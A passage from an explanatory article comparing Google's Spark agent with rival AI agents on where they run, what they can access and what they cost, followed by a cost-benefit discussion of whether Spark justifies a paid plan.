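The biggest practical difference between Spark and its rivals is whose computer does the work. The entries for ChatGPT agent and Claude Cowork describe those products as they were at launch and may well be out of date.

| Agent | Where it runs | What it can reach | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spark, December 2026 | Google's cloud, plus the user's Chrome or Mac if connected | Google's apps once switched on, more than 50 outside apps, websites | Free in six countries since 17 November and in 184 more markets since early December, with higher limits on paid plans |
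| Perplexity Computer, August 2026 | Perplexity's cloud | Services the user connects, including Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 | $200 a month |
| OpenClaw | A machine the user sets up | Whatever the user gives it access to | Free software, but the user pays for the machine and usually for the model |
| ChatGPT agent, at launch in July 2025 | OpenAI's cloud | Websites, and accounts the user connects or signs in to | Included in plans from $20 a month |
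| Claude Cowork, at launch in January 2026 | The user's own Mac | Folders the user chooses, and connected services | Included in plans from $100 a month |

Spark needs the least setup for people who already use Gmail and Google Calendar. They still have to switch on the Google apps in the settings, which takes a few clicks. Android Authority therefore slightly overstates the case by writing that Spark needs no external connections, though Google does describe these connections as native.

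OpenClaw takes more work to set up, but its users control the machine, including which model it uses, what it stores and when to wipe it. They also have to secure it, which is a lot to ask of someone who only wants a newsletter summary.

Android Authority preferred Perplexity Computer for work outside Google's services. It connects to far more professional tools, including the customer-management platforms Salesforce and HubSpot. Whether it's worth $200 a month depends on the work, and the price seems hard to justify for a task like complaining about a mattress.

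OpenAI now also has Dots, which Deutscher contrasted with Gemini's Mac app, so ChatGPT agent may no longer be OpenAI's closest equivalent to Spark. None of the trials compared Spark with any of these agents on the same personal jobs, so there is little basis for saying which is most reliable.

### Whether Spark was worth $100, and whether it is now

Peters concluded that Spark wasn't good enough to be the only reason to pay for AI Ultra. He could have done every job himself, although it would have taken longer.

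A rough calculation supports him. Suppose each job saves 15 minutes, as the mattress complaint did, and checking the result takes three. The net saving of 12 minutes is worth $5 to someone who values their time at $25 an hour, so Spark would have to do 20 such jobs a month to justify a $100 monthly plan, or four to justify a $20 one. The calculation is a little unfair to Google, since both plans include much more than Spark.

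Few people have 20 such jobs a month. TechCrunch's reviewer thought Google struggled to find personal uses that made Spark a must-have, and Peters called his own tasks "relatively inconsequential". AInauten quotes a colleague of Peters and Pierce who objected that the idea of productivity behind these agents misses what needs fixing in the world.

The verdict was therefore reasonable in June, but by late August it no longer applied to most Americans who wanted to try Spark. Android Authority, writing after the price had fallen to $20, thought Spark was increasingly good value despite its defects. The agent is now free, so price is no longer a reason to avoid it, although free accounts have tighter limits.

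Peters' other objection was to the attention Spark required, which a lower price wouldn't reduce. Someone who spends 15 minutes watching Spark do a 15-minute job saves no time. Spark is most likely to be worth using for jobs that are slow to do but quick to check, such as finding an old order and drafting a complaint about it. It's a poor fit for a list of 30 events whose dates all need verifying.
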